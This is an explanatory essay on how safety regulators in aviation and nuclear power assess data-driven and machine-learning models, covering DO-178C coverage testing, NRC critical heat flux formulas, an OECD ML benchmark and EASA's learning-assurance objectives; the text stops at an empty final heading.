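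Suppose a programmer had added `and not maintenance_mode` to silence the horn in the workshop, and had forgotten to remove it. No requirement mentions maintenance mode, so none of the four tests switches it on. The code passes all of them and even achieves full decision coverage. But the MC/DC analysis reveals a condition that no test has shown to affect the decision's outcome, so someone looks for the requirement behind it. Structural coverage is partly meant to find such unintended functions. Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that testers can reach full MC/DC only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code's branches, because they derive the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code.

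### The same steps with a neural network

Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel tried to follow DO-178C while building a network that finds airport signs in images from an aircraft's camera (*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*). Their project can be compared with the horn step by step.

| Link | Horn | Sign network | Does it hold for the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| System requirement to software requirement | Impairment becomes 10,000 feet | "Within 75 metres" becomes "10 to 30 pixels high" | Yes |
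| Software requirement to design | An engineer writes three conditions | Training on 275 simulated images sets the weights | Only by way of the data |
| Design to code | One line | General-purpose loops that multiply and add | Yes |
| Code back to requirement | Each condition has its requirement | No weight has one | No |
| Requirement to test | Four tests | Folders of images, each named after a requirement | Yes |
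| Test to code | MC/DC | One image runs practically all the code | Yes, but it means little |

The chain holds at both ends but breaks in the middle, because nobody can point to the weights that implement the 75-metre requirement or say what a given weight is for. An earlier analysis, *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022), calls mapping requirements to weights practically impossible. It also considers whether developers could load the weights as a data file, like a configuration table. DO-178C allows this, but the developer must then verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which is practical for a short table but not for a large network.

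Their solution works only for Level D. They treat the trained network as a set of low-level requirements, and Level D has no objectives for those and requires no structural coverage. On that reading, a network can meet every Level D objective even though the link is still missing, because Level D does not require anyone to show it.

The sign network could read signs aloud to the pilot (Level D), brake the aircraft if the pilot ignores a "do not enter" sign (Level C), or guide an aircraft that taxis by itself (Level B or A). The last two uses, including the braking mitigation, fall under objectives that the network cannot meet in the usual way, but the first does not.

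Even where the link from requirement to test holds, a passed test can be weaker evidence for a learned model than for ordinary software. The network found more than 99% of the signs in the test images, against a requirement of 95%. The developers reached that score by examining its failures on test images, correcting or adding data, and retraining it. Fixing a fault and repeating the test is routine for ordinary software, but repeated correction can fit a learned model to the test set. The score then becomes a poor guide to performance on new images unless the developers draw a fresh test set. Only about 50 of the images were real, and the rest came from a flight simulator.

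### Full coverage from a single image

The code for one common type of network layer amounts to a short loop:

- For each neuron, multiply every input by its weight and add up the results.
- If the total is above zero, pass it on. Otherwise pass on zero.

The program runs this loop for every neuron, whatever the image. Some totals will normally be above zero and others below, so a single image exercises both outcomes of the only decision in the code. That decision has one condition, so one image is also enough for full MC/DC. If the trained weights were replaced with random numbers, the code and its coverage would stay the same, but the network could no longer find signs. Coverage of this code therefore shows almost nothing about what the network does.

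Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) reported in *DeepXplore* that, in most of the networks they tested, one randomly chosen input exercised 100% of the code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. A neuron counted as activated if its output exceeded a set threshold. They proposed measuring neuron coverage, the share of neurons activated, instead of code coverage. By searching for inputs that activated many neurons and made similar networks disagree, they found thousands of errors. One driving network correctly turned left for one image but turned right, into a guardrail, for a slightly darker version. They caution, though, that high neuron coverage alone may not expose many errors.

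*Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) adapts MC/DC to neural networks. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) explains that the tests must then show that each neuron in one layer independently affects the neurons in the next. Such measures are harder to satisfy than code coverage, but it is less clear what satisfying them proves. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) objects that a condition in ordinary code distinguishes situations that need different treatment, such as being in the air or on the ground. Developers cannot assign such a meaning to a neuron and can only look for one after training, so tests that cover every neuron may still miss a situation that matters.

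### What the industry found in 2020 and 2021

*Final Report AFE 87* (2020) came from a project of the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research consortium. The project's participants included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the FAA. The report concluded that learned components remove the basis for assuring individual items, because data replace written requirements and engineers can no longer understand the design by inspecting its structure. It also concluded that a training set cannot serve as the specification. A training set contains only examples, which are not guaranteed to represent all the inputs the component will meet, whereas a specification for the horn covers every altitude. The report judged the existing guidance "necessary but insufficient" for machine learning.

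Dmitriev and colleagues argue that the problem is confined to individual items. They think ML components can meet the objectives of ARP4754A, the edition before ARP4754B, because those objectives treat each item as a black box. AVSI gives two reasons to doubt this, the first of which concerns redundancy. Manufacturers run the same software on several computers to survive a hardware failure, assuming that careful development has kept design errors out of the software. If that assumption is weak, every copy may make the same mistake at once.

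The second reason is that safety assessments do not assign software a failure rate. They assume that development at the right level makes a dangerous design error sufficiently unlikely. But a network's requirements may include an error rate, and the sign network may miss one sign in twenty. A system designer can still treat the network as a black box, but has to plan for regular errors.

In April 2021 a joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE published a statement of concerns, numbered AIR6988 in the United States and ER-022 in Europe. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), as the document is titled, compares the aerospace standards with typical ML development and sets out what a new standard would need. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, summarise its concerns:

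- Existing standards do not address specifications that consist of data.
- Gaps in the training data can cause unintended behaviour, which is hard to predict and detect.
- Designers and users may be unable to interpret what the model does.
- Conventional systems have to cope with the uncertainty of its outputs.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA and the FAA endorsed these concerns. The planned joint standard ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to address them, and EASA had already begun work on the same problems in 2020 under the name "learning assurance". The list of concerns includes loss of traceability and poor explanations, but it has no separate entry for a model that has learned a correlation and fails when someone acts on that correlation.

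### Does tracing provide a causal justification?

Under DO-178C, tracing software to its requirements does not give it a causal justification, so learned software has not lost one. Holloway explains that the standard takes the requirements as given and assumes that they already contain everything needed for safety. If that assumption holds, software that meets its requirements is safe. Tracing does not test the assumption, because it shows only that the programmers implemented the requirements, whether or not the requirements were right.

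Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, wrote in a 2020 column in Communications of the ACM that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". In hundreds of cases over forty years, she had not seen one caused by faulty implementation of correct, complete and safe requirements. In one of her examples, engineers reused software from the Ariane 4 rocket, where it had been safe, in the Ariane 5, and it led to the loss of the rocket. This is one expert's reading of accident reports, not a statistical sample.

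In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. The software did what its requirements specified, but Boeing had wrongly expected crews to recognise the problem and counteract it in time.

A good argument on the other side is that DO-178C is only part of the process, and that engineers using the other two standards have to examine how failures arise and whether the requirements are right. Under DO-178C, when programmers add a requirement that does not follow from a higher one, it must go back to the safety assessment. The horn's threshold is based on knowledge of how thin air affects people, and tracing links the code to that knowledge. An engineer can read the line of code and know that the horn will sound at 14,000 feet even if nobody has tested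 that altitude. If doctors discovered that impairment begins lower down, engineers could use the trace to find the number to change.

In MC/DC testing, the tester changes one condition, holds the others fixed and observes whether the horn stops. This is a small controlled experiment that gives causal knowledge of the program, though not of the aircraft or its crew.

Tracing can only pass on an existing causal justification, so restoring tracing for learned models would not be enough. The chemical plant's model of pressure excursions could have a written requirement to estimate release rates from severity, fully documented data and a passed test for every clause. It would still direct operators to the wrong excursions, because nobody had required it to predict what happens if they do not intervene.

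The case for DO-178C rests largely on its record. Rushby noted in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been attributed to a software error, although the 737 MAX has since made that claim harder to defend. He also identified a little-discussed gap in the previous edition, DO-178B. It set 28 objectives for Level D and 66 for Level A, nearly all concerned with correctness, but never explained why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, likewise write that little is known about whether software safety standards work, despite aviation's good record.

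Rushby suggests that the record may be partly due to experienced companies, thorough accident investigations and designs that change slowly. These are confounders, like severity in the plant's records, because careful companies might also have built safe software under a different standard. The record also comes from software that people wrote. In *Certification Opportunities for IMA*, a set of slides on modular avionics, Rushby had already advised against treating a learning system as just another way to implement software and applying DO-178B to it.

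## Have safety regulators accepted data-driven models before?

Nuclear regulators have for decades accepted some formulas whose coefficients engineers fitted to experiments and cannot derive from theory. Some of these formulas predict when boiling will stop cooling nuclear fuel properly, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has reviewed them since it began work in 1975. The weights in a neural network are similar, in that nobody can say why a particular weight has the value it has, and this is why such networks fit DO-178C so badly.

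NRC reviewers described how they judge these formulas in *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models* (Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, 2019, NUREG/KM-0013). The report draws on forty years of reviews and lists about forty industry reports on such models. It was meant as a textbook for reviewers, so it has no legal force, and the NRC's website still lists it as a draft for comment.

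### How boiling stops cooling the fuel

A fuel rod is a thin metal tube, the cladding, filled with pellets that produce heat. In a pressurised-water reactor, water flows up between the rods. At high power, bubbles form on the cladding, grow and break away, and cooler liquid takes their place. This removes enough heat to keep the cladding relatively cool.

The heat flux is the heat passing through each square metre of cladding each second. Above a certain level, called the critical heat flux (CHF), vapour keeps the liquid away from the metal. Vapour removes heat poorly, but the pellets go on producing heat at almost the same rate, so the cladding quickly gets much hotter and may weaken or melt.

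Boiling-water reactors have a related problem called dryout. High in the core, the flow is mostly steam, and a thin film of water cools each rod. Evaporation and the passing steam thin the film, while landing droplets replenish it. If the film disappears, the cladding heats up, usually less abruptly than in the other case.

Physicists can describe all this but cannot calculate it from first principles. Kaizer and colleagues write that the ultimate cause of the vapour barrier is not fully understood, though most specialists suspect that bubbles crowd together at the surface. Another theory is that a thin layer of liquid dries out beneath a blanket of vapour. Zhao (2018), *Predicting Departure from Nucleate Boiling with Advanced Data- and Physics-Driven Approaches*, reports that researchers had proposed more than 500 prediction tools without agreeing on a mechanism. Zhao combined the two theories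 in a new model, which still needed constants tuned to data. Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2024) write in *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* that reactor design still requires formulas fitted to tests of the particular fuel design, because theoretical models are not accurate enough.

### From a fitted formula to a safety limit

To get the data, engineers build a copy of part of a fuel assembly, often five rods by five, and heat it electrically. They set the pressure, flow and inlet temperature, then slowly raise the power until the temperature measured in one of the rods jumps, typically by 11 to 28 °C in under a second. A computer code calculates the conditions in the water at that moment, and the engineers fit a formula that predicts CHF from five to ten quantities such as pressure and flow.

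Analysts then simulate the reactor in normal operation and in the disturbances it can expect during its life. At every point along the fuel they calculate

DNBR = predicted CHF / actual heat flux

DNBR stands for departure from nucleate boiling ratio. A five-by-five assembly has 36 channels between and around its rods, and a code that divides each channel into 48 heights calculates 1,728 of these ratios at every time step. A ratio of 1 means that the formula predicts departure from nucleate boiling at that point. Because the formula has errors, the lowest ratio has to stay above a limit somewhat higher than 1.

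For pressurised-water reactors, NRC guidance calls for a 95% probability, at 95% confidence, that the hottest rod avoids the transition. Engineers derive this "95/95" limit from the ratio of measured to predicted CHF in tests. Suppose 1,000 tests give normally distributed ratios with a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.08. If these figures were exact, 5% of ratios would fall below 1.00 − 1.645 × 0.08. But they come from a sample, so engineers replace 1.645 with a larger tolerance factor, about 1.73 for 1,000 tests. With this factor, 95% of such samples would give a bound at or below the true value that 5% of ratios fall below.

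- Lower bound on the ratio: 1.00 − 1.73 × 0.08 = 0.862
- DNBR limit: 1 / 0.862 = 1.16

Vendors usually round up, in this case to 1.17. If the formula predicts a CHF of 2,000 kilowatts per square metre, the reactor may then run at up to about 1,710 kilowatts per square metre.

Less data makes the limit stricter. With the same mean and standard deviation, the limit would be 1.18 with 100 tests and 1.22 with 30. A more accurate formula relaxes the limit. If the standard deviation fell to 0.04, the limit would be 1.07 and the hottest point could carry about 8% more heat, which is a commercial reason to try machine learning here.

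### What NRC reviewers look for

Kaizer and colleagues set three conditions for trusting a model: the experimental data must be appropriate, the developers must have generated the model logically, and they must have measured its error well enough. Kaizer and colleagues divide each condition into smaller goals, rank the possible evidence for each goal from weakest to strongest, and record which level NRC staff have usually accepted.

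Reviewers want the data to come from a test facility whose results agree with those of an established one. For pressurised-water reactors, the test bundle is normally identical to a symmetric portion of the real assembly. A model tested on very different fuel is hard to justify, because the formula must account for effects of the assembly's shape that the computer code leaves out.

The requirements for generating the model are much looser. Two of the goals concern what goes into the formula and why it has that form.

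| Level | Does the formula contain the necessary quantities? | Is there a reason for its mathematical form? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It contains everything measured in the experiment | The developers describe the basis of the form |
| 2 | It contains the quantities that earlier models used and that specialists consider most important | They also explain how they developed it and justify its essential elements |
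| 3 | The developers demonstrate from first principles that nothing is missing | They give a very thorough account, including the history of the form |

Staff have most often accepted level 2 for both the necessary quantities and the mathematical form. Kaizer and colleagues say it would be ideal to prove from first principles which quantities are necessary, but they know of no first-principles understanding complete enough to support such a proof. For the mathematical form, the top level requires a history and a justification, and no level requires a derivation from physics.

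They even say that, arguably, "it would be possible to guess both the model form and coefficients". They see no reason to reject such a model if its developers had validated it appropriately and quantified its uncertainty, and if it behaved in a physically reasonable way over its intended range of use. Even when a formula's form comes from physics, reviewers credit it only with the predictive ability shown in its tests.

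The case for the formula therefore depends mostly on validation. Developers typically fit the formula to 70% or 80% of the data and test it on the rest. They also state a permitted range for each input, and the computer code usually reports an error or stops if a simulation leaves that range. But the ranges can include untested combinations of inputs. If all the low-pressure tests used low flow and all the high-pressure tests used high flow, a simulation with low pressure and high flow would pass the range check even though no test was done near those conditions. Staff therefore usually expect plots of every pair of inputs, or 15 plots for six inputs.

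A formula that is accurate on average can also predict too high a CHF in some region, which is the dangerous direction. Reviewers used to look for such regions by plotting the errors against one input at a time. In recent reviews they have also examined three inputs together, which has revealed several dangerous regions that required further analysis or testing. If one group of tests has clearly worse errors than the others, the developers should set the limit from that group alone. Finally, reviewers check that predictions rise and fall with each input in a way that is consistent with known physics.

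### How far the precedent reaches

The NRC's practice is a strong precedent for accepting a model without a theory of why it works. The agency knew the mechanism was uncertain, wrote down what it would accept instead, and applied those criteria to a limit that protects the fuel in every American power reactor.

But these formulas do have causal justification, which comes from controlled experiments, not plant records, and the tests use a close copy of the real fuel. The formulas only have to identify when the heat flux is too high. Engineers know without the formulas that reducing the reactor's power will lower it.

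Developers also use physical knowledge where data is missing. Some make their formula predict a CHF of zero at zero flow, a condition the tests may not cover. They can defend this as a safe choice only because they know the true value is much higher, since still water can also boil and remove heat.

Controlled tests don't guarantee that the formula includes every variable that matters. Two points in a reactor can have the same pressure, flow and steam content but different critical heat fluxes if the heat was distributed differently along the rod below them. Kaizer and colleagues suggest that the usual inputs miss details such as how close the steam is to the wall. A formula fitted only to evenly heated rods could pass every test on such rods and still be wrong in a reactor, where heating is uneven. Engineers had to suspect that the heating pattern mattered before they could test other patterns.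 Those tests revealed the problem, and engineers now apply a correction factor.

A model with five to ten inputs is also much easier to check than many ML components, which have far more. A model that uses two hundred sensor readings, like the batch-overheating model described earlier, would need 19,900 plots to show every pair, and no one would know how its output should vary with most of the readings.

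The precedent is weakest on rare failures. A 95/95 limit allows a 5% chance that the true CHF is below the bound. That is acceptable partly because the reactor rarely runs at the limit and because crossing it does not necessarily damage the fuel immediately. The NRC's acceptance of 5% is not evidence that a regulator would accept test statistics alone for a function that must fail no more than once in a billion hours.

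Joshua Kaizer, lead author of the NRC framework, also chairs the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) AI subcommittee on model credibility, which is developing a similar framework for ML models that predict physical quantities. In an abstract of that work, *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, he asks why machine learning should raise unique problems when engineers have used data-driven models for over a century. He proposes starting from axioms because a checklist based on past reviews may miss new kinds of error. He also treats physics-based models as a special case of data-driven ones, "a case where more information is known than the current data reveals". On this view, knowing the mechanism is valuable additional evidence, and a model without a known mechanism needs more support from other evidence.

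### Machine learning on the same problem

The NRC has published 24,579 CHF measurements, collected over sixty years from 59 sources. All come from single, evenly heated vertical tubes. Researchers had already used them to build a well-known lookup table, a data-driven model that gives CHF for combinations of pressure, flow and steam content. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) then based an international machine learning benchmark on the database.

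*Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei et al., 2025) presents preliminary results for 48 models from 31 institutions. Reactor suppliers such as Westinghouse and Framatome took part, and the NRC entered its own neural network. The organisers held back 560 further measurements as a blind test. Some lay within the range of the public data, to test interpolation, and the others lay outside it, to test extrapolation.

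| Data | Measurements | Errors of the best models, compared with the lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Public database | 24,579 | 3 to 5 times smaller |
| Blind, within the public range | about 310 | 2 to 3 times smaller |
| Blind, tubes wider than 16 mm | 219 | Up to 2 times smaller |
| Blind, mass flux above 8,000 kg/m² per second | 34 | No comparison possible |

Mass flux is the mass of water passing through each square metre of the channel each second. The public figures overstate the models' accuracy because participants also used those data for training. The blind results within the range are still impressive and are the kind of evidence the NRC seeks under its framework. Errors grew considerably outside the range, as the organisers had expected.

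The organisers also asked for predictions in which one input changed while the others stayed fixed, to see whether the results were physically plausible. Most models showed no obvious overfitting, although some gave strangely constant results. The models disagreed widely where there were no measurements nearby, even inside the nominal range of the data. Checking the range of each input separately would miss these gaps in the data.

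Nearly all the models used the heated length of the tube as an input, although Le Corre and colleagues note that it has a "clear correlation (but no causation!)" with CHF in the database. Abulawi, Lim and colleagues, who also entered a model, report in *Critical Heat Flux Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification With Bayesian Optimization* that their network improved significantly when they later added inputs including inlet subcooling, which measures how far the incoming water is from boiling.

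Some or all of such an improvement could come from simple bookkeeping. In an evenly heated tube, the heat that enters through the wall equals the heat that the water gains. If q is the heat flux, D the diameter, L the heated length, G the mass flux and Δh the heat gained by each kilogram of water, then

q × πDL = G × (πD²/4) × Δh, so q = G × D × Δh / (4L)

The pressure, inlet subcooling and outlet steam content determine Δh, the heat gained per kilogram. A network that also receives the tube's dimensions and the mass flux can therefore calculate the heat flux at which each experiment ended without learning anything about what limits boiling. For example, if a tube is 8 mm wide and 2 m long, the mass flux is 2,000 kg per square metre per second and Δh is 600 kJ per kilogram, the heat flux must have been 1,200 kW per square metre.

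A model that had learned only this formula would score almost perfectly on held-back data, because every record comes from a tube at its critical heat flux. But if the same tube ran safely at half the power, the water would gain 300 kJ per kilogram and the model would predict a CHF of 600. That is the tube's actual heat flux, so the calculated DNBR would be 1 at any power. The higher score of Abulawi and colleagues' network does not show whether it learned this shortcut. A reviewer could check by changing the power in a simulation and seeing whether the predicted limit changed in proportion.

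### Hybrid models in a rod bundle

Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, tested whether models trained on tube data would work in a reactor's rod bundles. Their earlier models used inlet conditions, and one reached an average error of 2.9% on tubes. That approach assumes an isolated channel, where the heat balance holds. In a bundle, water flows sideways between channels, and this mixing breaks the link between conditions at the inlet and those further up. They therefore removed inlet subcooling and heated length from the inputs and kept only diameter, pressure, mass flux and local steam content.

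The average error on tubes quadrupled to about 12%. The researchers accepted lower accuracy on the test data to use inputs whose relation to CHF was more likely to hold in a bundle. A developer who looked only at the test score would have chosen the inputs that gave the lower error.

Two of their three models were hybrids. A hybrid starts with an existing formula or table and trains a neural network to predict its error:

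hybrid prediction = existing model's prediction + network's correction

The starting points for the hybrids here were the lookup table and a formula called the Bowring correlation. Both were largely fitted to data, so the hybrids take from them mostly a well-tested pattern of behaviour, rather than the physics that people often say hybrids add to machine learning.

Furlong and colleagues compared the models with eight experiments on a five-by-five bundle. The table gives the average size of the error in predicted CHF, ignoring its direction.

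| Model | Average error | Predictions that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| W-3, a formula made for rod bundles | 24.9% | 0 of 8 |
| Bowring correlation | 24.4% | 0 of 8 |
| Lookup table | 21.3% | 0 of 8 |
| Neural network alone | 14.8% | 0 of 8 |
| Bowring hybrid | 16.8% | 0 of 8 |
| Lookup-table hybrid | 6.4% | 6 of 8 |

The researchers report a 1.3% error for the lookup-table hybrid, but high and low errors partly cancel in that figure. Without this cancellation, the error is 6.4%, still clearly the lowest on these tests. On tubes, the hybrid and the network alone both had an average error of 11.6%, so the tube tests did not show how differently the two would perform in a bundle.

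Furlong and colleagues acknowledge that the most accurate model was also the only one to err in the dangerous direction. All the others predicted trouble too early in every test. A 95/95 limit can allow for such errors, but only with enough data. The hybrid's eight measured-to-predicted ratios have a mean of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.09. For eight tests the tolerance factor is about 3.19, which gives a limit of about 1.40. The plain lookup table's ratios average 1.28, with a slightly smaller standard deviation of 0.08. On this evidence, the network removed most of the table's bias without making its errors more consistent.

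These results also depend on a simulation setting for how strongly water mixes between channels. Changing it can shift the predicted CHF by more than 50%. Furlong and colleagues used a value that an earlier study had optimised for this same test bundle, so errors could be larger on a bundle without a tuned value.

The main shortage is of bundle data. *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data for Phase II* (Iskhakov, 2025) gathers published tests with uneven heating for the benchmark's second phase. According to OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*, that phase will begin with unevenly heated tubes and with ring-shaped channels, for which it has 2,215 measurements, and move on to bundles later. Participants will have to quantify the uncertainty of their predictions and try to explain them. The first submissions are due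 in September 2027.

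## What does European aviation regulation require of a learned component?

EASA is setting out its expectations for ML components largely in advance, because it has no history with them comparable to the forty years of fitted formulas that NRC reviewers could draw on when they wrote down what they look for. The expectations cover data, training and testing in detail. Few of them are binding yet, and they depend partly on the EU's general AI law, which was amended in July 2026.

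### From the AI Act to aviation rules

The EU's general law on AI is the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many AI components that keep a regulated product safe. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a drone-training site, lists the subjects of these requirements: risk management (Article 9), data governance (10), technical documentation (11), record-keeping (12), transparency (13), human oversight (14), and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (15).

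These articles apply to aircraft manufacturers only indirectly, through aviation rules. Article 108 of the Act amends the Basic Regulation, aviation's framework law, to require the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them and amended the Basic Regulation. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems embedded in products. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* explains that the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support are in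 place. Aviation also needs the extra time because its own AI rules are still proposals.

EASA published the first of these, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, as a draft for comment on 10 November 2025. It contains general specifications for trustworthy AI that EASA intends for use across aviation. A second proposal will connect them to the existing rules for particular domains, such as airworthiness and air traffic management. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the second proposal would follow in 2026. It had not appeared by EASA's AI conference in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Comments on the first proposal had closed in March, and EASA had not yet responded to them.

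In the meantime, EASA works from a series of concept papers. The first, from December 2021, covered systems that assist people, and Issue 02, from March 2024, added systems that share tasks with them. EASA writes that Issue 02 is not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", but that the agency may refer to it in individual certification projects. EASA can do this through a special condition, which is an extra requirement for a design with novel features that the existing code does not adequately cover. The UK CAA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* gives an example from small aeroplanes, where EASA considered a special condition necessary because the code had no adequate requirements for explainability or for an ethics assessment.

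EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 in June and took comments until 12 August. The issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit facts and rules. It also adds advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent.

### A corrosion forecast as an example

Issue 02 includes a use case called "Controlling corrosion by usage-driven inspections", and an illustrative version of it can show what the guidance demands. Airlines regularly open up hidden parts of an airframe to look for corrosion. A model that forecasts corrosion from where an aircraft has flown and parked could let an airline inspect some aircraft earlier and others later. The inspection is a mitigation, so the model helps determine when a mitigation happens.

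EASA first asks how much of the decision people hand over to the learned component. Its paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities describes four levels (EASA, 2026).

| Level | EASA's description | What the corrosion model would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sort old inspection reports |
| 1 | Assists a person who decides | Show a forecast to the maintenance planner |
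| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Move inspections unless the planner objects |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Schedule inspections by itself |

Suppose the airline chooses Level 1. The developer also has to assess the harm a wrong forecast could do, much as for any other system. If a later, more thorough inspection would still find the damage before the structure became dangerous, the worst effect might be major, which corresponds to assurance level C. If a missed inspection could lead directly to the loss of the aircraft, the level would be A, and EASA would not currently accept the model.

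### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA uses learning assurance in place of tracing code back to requirements. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote its definition, which requires planned actions to show that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected", so that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalises well enough and is robust.

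Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V that runs down from the system's requirements to the detailed design and the code, then back up through tests at each level. EASA adds a second V for data and learning, making the diagram a W. The developer goes down from the requirements to the data, up to a trained and verified model, down again to the software or hardware that will run it, and up to tests of the complete system. The numbered objectives along this path have prefixes such as DM for data management and LM for learning management.

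The developer begins by declaring the operational design domain (ODD). For the corrosion model, the ODD might cover aircraft up to 25 years old and set ranges for humidity, temperature, flights per day and the share of nights parked near the sea. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of Proposed Issue 03, reports that EASA calls the operational domain and the ODD a "proxy" for traceability. The airline can check that the aircraft was within the declared conditions, even though nobody can trace a forecast back to a rule.

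Objectives DM-07 and DM-08 call for the developer to set standards for the data, including its completeness, accuracy and labelling, and to verify that the datasets meet them. Suppose the developer has 20,000 inspection records, each with the five conditions and a label for whether the inspector found corrosion beyond the permitted limit. The labels are accurate only if the inspections were, so someone has to check whether different inspectors applied the limit in the same way. The developer also has to keep the training and test data independent. If one aircraft's 2021 inspection is in the training set and its 2023 inspection is in the test set, the model can score well by recognising the aircraft.

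The data must also cover the ODD. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the ODD has no safety gaps, under objectives including DM-08 and LM-16. One method it suggests is to divide the ODD into small boxes, called hypercubes, and check the density of the data and the stability of the model in each. Like the NRC's plots of paired inputs, this finds untested combinations, such as an old aircraft in a hot, humid place.

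Dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into boxes and counting the records in each quickly becomes impractical. If the developer divides each of five conditions into ten bands, there are 100,000 boxes, so 20,000 records leave at least 80,000 empty. Ten conditions would give ten billion boxes. The developer can use wider bands, exclude combinations that never occur, collect more records or narrow the ODD. The developer has to justify each choice by arguing which differences matter, and record counts don't show that.

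During training, the developer works towards performance metrics chosen in advance (LM-02). Training takes place offline, so the model stops learning before it enters service. If the developer wants credit for the training process, they need to qualify the training tools, which means showing that the tools are reliable (LM-03). Bezzecchi and colleagues write that the preferred approach is to rely on these tools as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model.

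Verification uses independent data that reflect operating conditions (LM-05). LM-04 also asks for a quantifiable generalisation bound, which is an upper limit on how often the model will be wrong on new cases. The simplest kind uses only the number of test records. If the model's error rate on n independent test records is e, then with confidence 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

e + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

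Suppose the corrosion model gets 3% of 4,000 test records wrong. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and the second term is 0.019, so the bound is 4.9%. Other bounds start from the training data and the model's complexity, but it is disputed whether they are tight enough to be useful for large networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine this kind of theory with extensive testing.

An average error rate can hide erratic behaviour, so EASA also asks for evidence that the model is stable and robust. A forecast should not jump from low to high risk because humidity changes from 71% to 72%, or become dangerously wrong when a weather station reports a faulty value. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) adds that these objectives apply across the whole ODD, including rare combinations of conditions, and that no finite set of tests can establish correct behaviour everywhere in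 a large input space.

Much of this was still a research question when EASA wrote Issue 02. EASA planned to complete the paper's means of compliance partly from the results of Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), an EU-funded project. MLEAP examined methods and tools for measuring generalisation, judging whether data are complete and representative, and testing robustness. LM-04, DM-08 and the robustness objectives require evidence of these properties.

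The developer then converts the trained model into the version that will run in service. For example, a model trained with 32-bit numbers might be converted to 8-bit numbers to run on a mechanic's tablet. Under LM-06, the developer must document such changes and show that they do not degrade the model's behaviour, for instance by running both versions on all 4,000 test records and examining every case where they disagree. A later change of hardware requires an analysis of which earlier evidence still applies, so the airline cannot assume that the old approval covers a new tablet.

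Finally, engineers test the component inside the complete system. For the corrosion model, this includes the database that supplies the weather records and the screen on which the planner reads the forecast. EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that under the NPA, organisations would have to define performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records once a component is in service. Updates would go through a controlled change process. If an airline postpones an inspection by two years, it may have to wait that long for the first evidence that the forecast was wrong.

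### Explanations for engineers and for users

EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability by audience. Development explainability gives the people who build, certify or investigate the component enough technical detail to find errors and justify the model's behaviour. Operational explainability gives the person using the component relevant information in time to act. A maintenance planner may have hours, but a pilot may have only seconds and couldn't use a full account of a neural network's calculations in flight.

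Bezzecchi and colleagues mention several ways to provide explanations. A developer can choose a model that people can interpret, extract approximate rules from one that they can't, or produce heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced the output. Applicants must also record data while the component is in service, so that investigators can reconstruct what it received and produced.

EASA does not strictly require full insight into a model's internal logic, which may be impossible, but it expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk. For the corrosion model, one such measure might be a fixed rule that every aircraft is inspected at least once every three years, whatever the forecast. This would limit the damage from a wrong forecast, though it would not explain how the model produced it.

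The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a stricter standard than EASA's. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose processing and decisions nobody can understand or track, are unsuitable for safety-critical uses in aviation. Applied literally, that standard would rule out many neural networks, however well they performed. Under EASA's position, they could still be accepted if the other evidence and safeguards were strong enough.

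Even a complete explanation describes only how the model calculated its output. A planner might learn from it that a forecast is low mostly because the aircraft spends many nights near the sea. If the planner knows that salt corrodes aluminium, that reason should make them suspicious of the forecast.

### Which components EASA will consider

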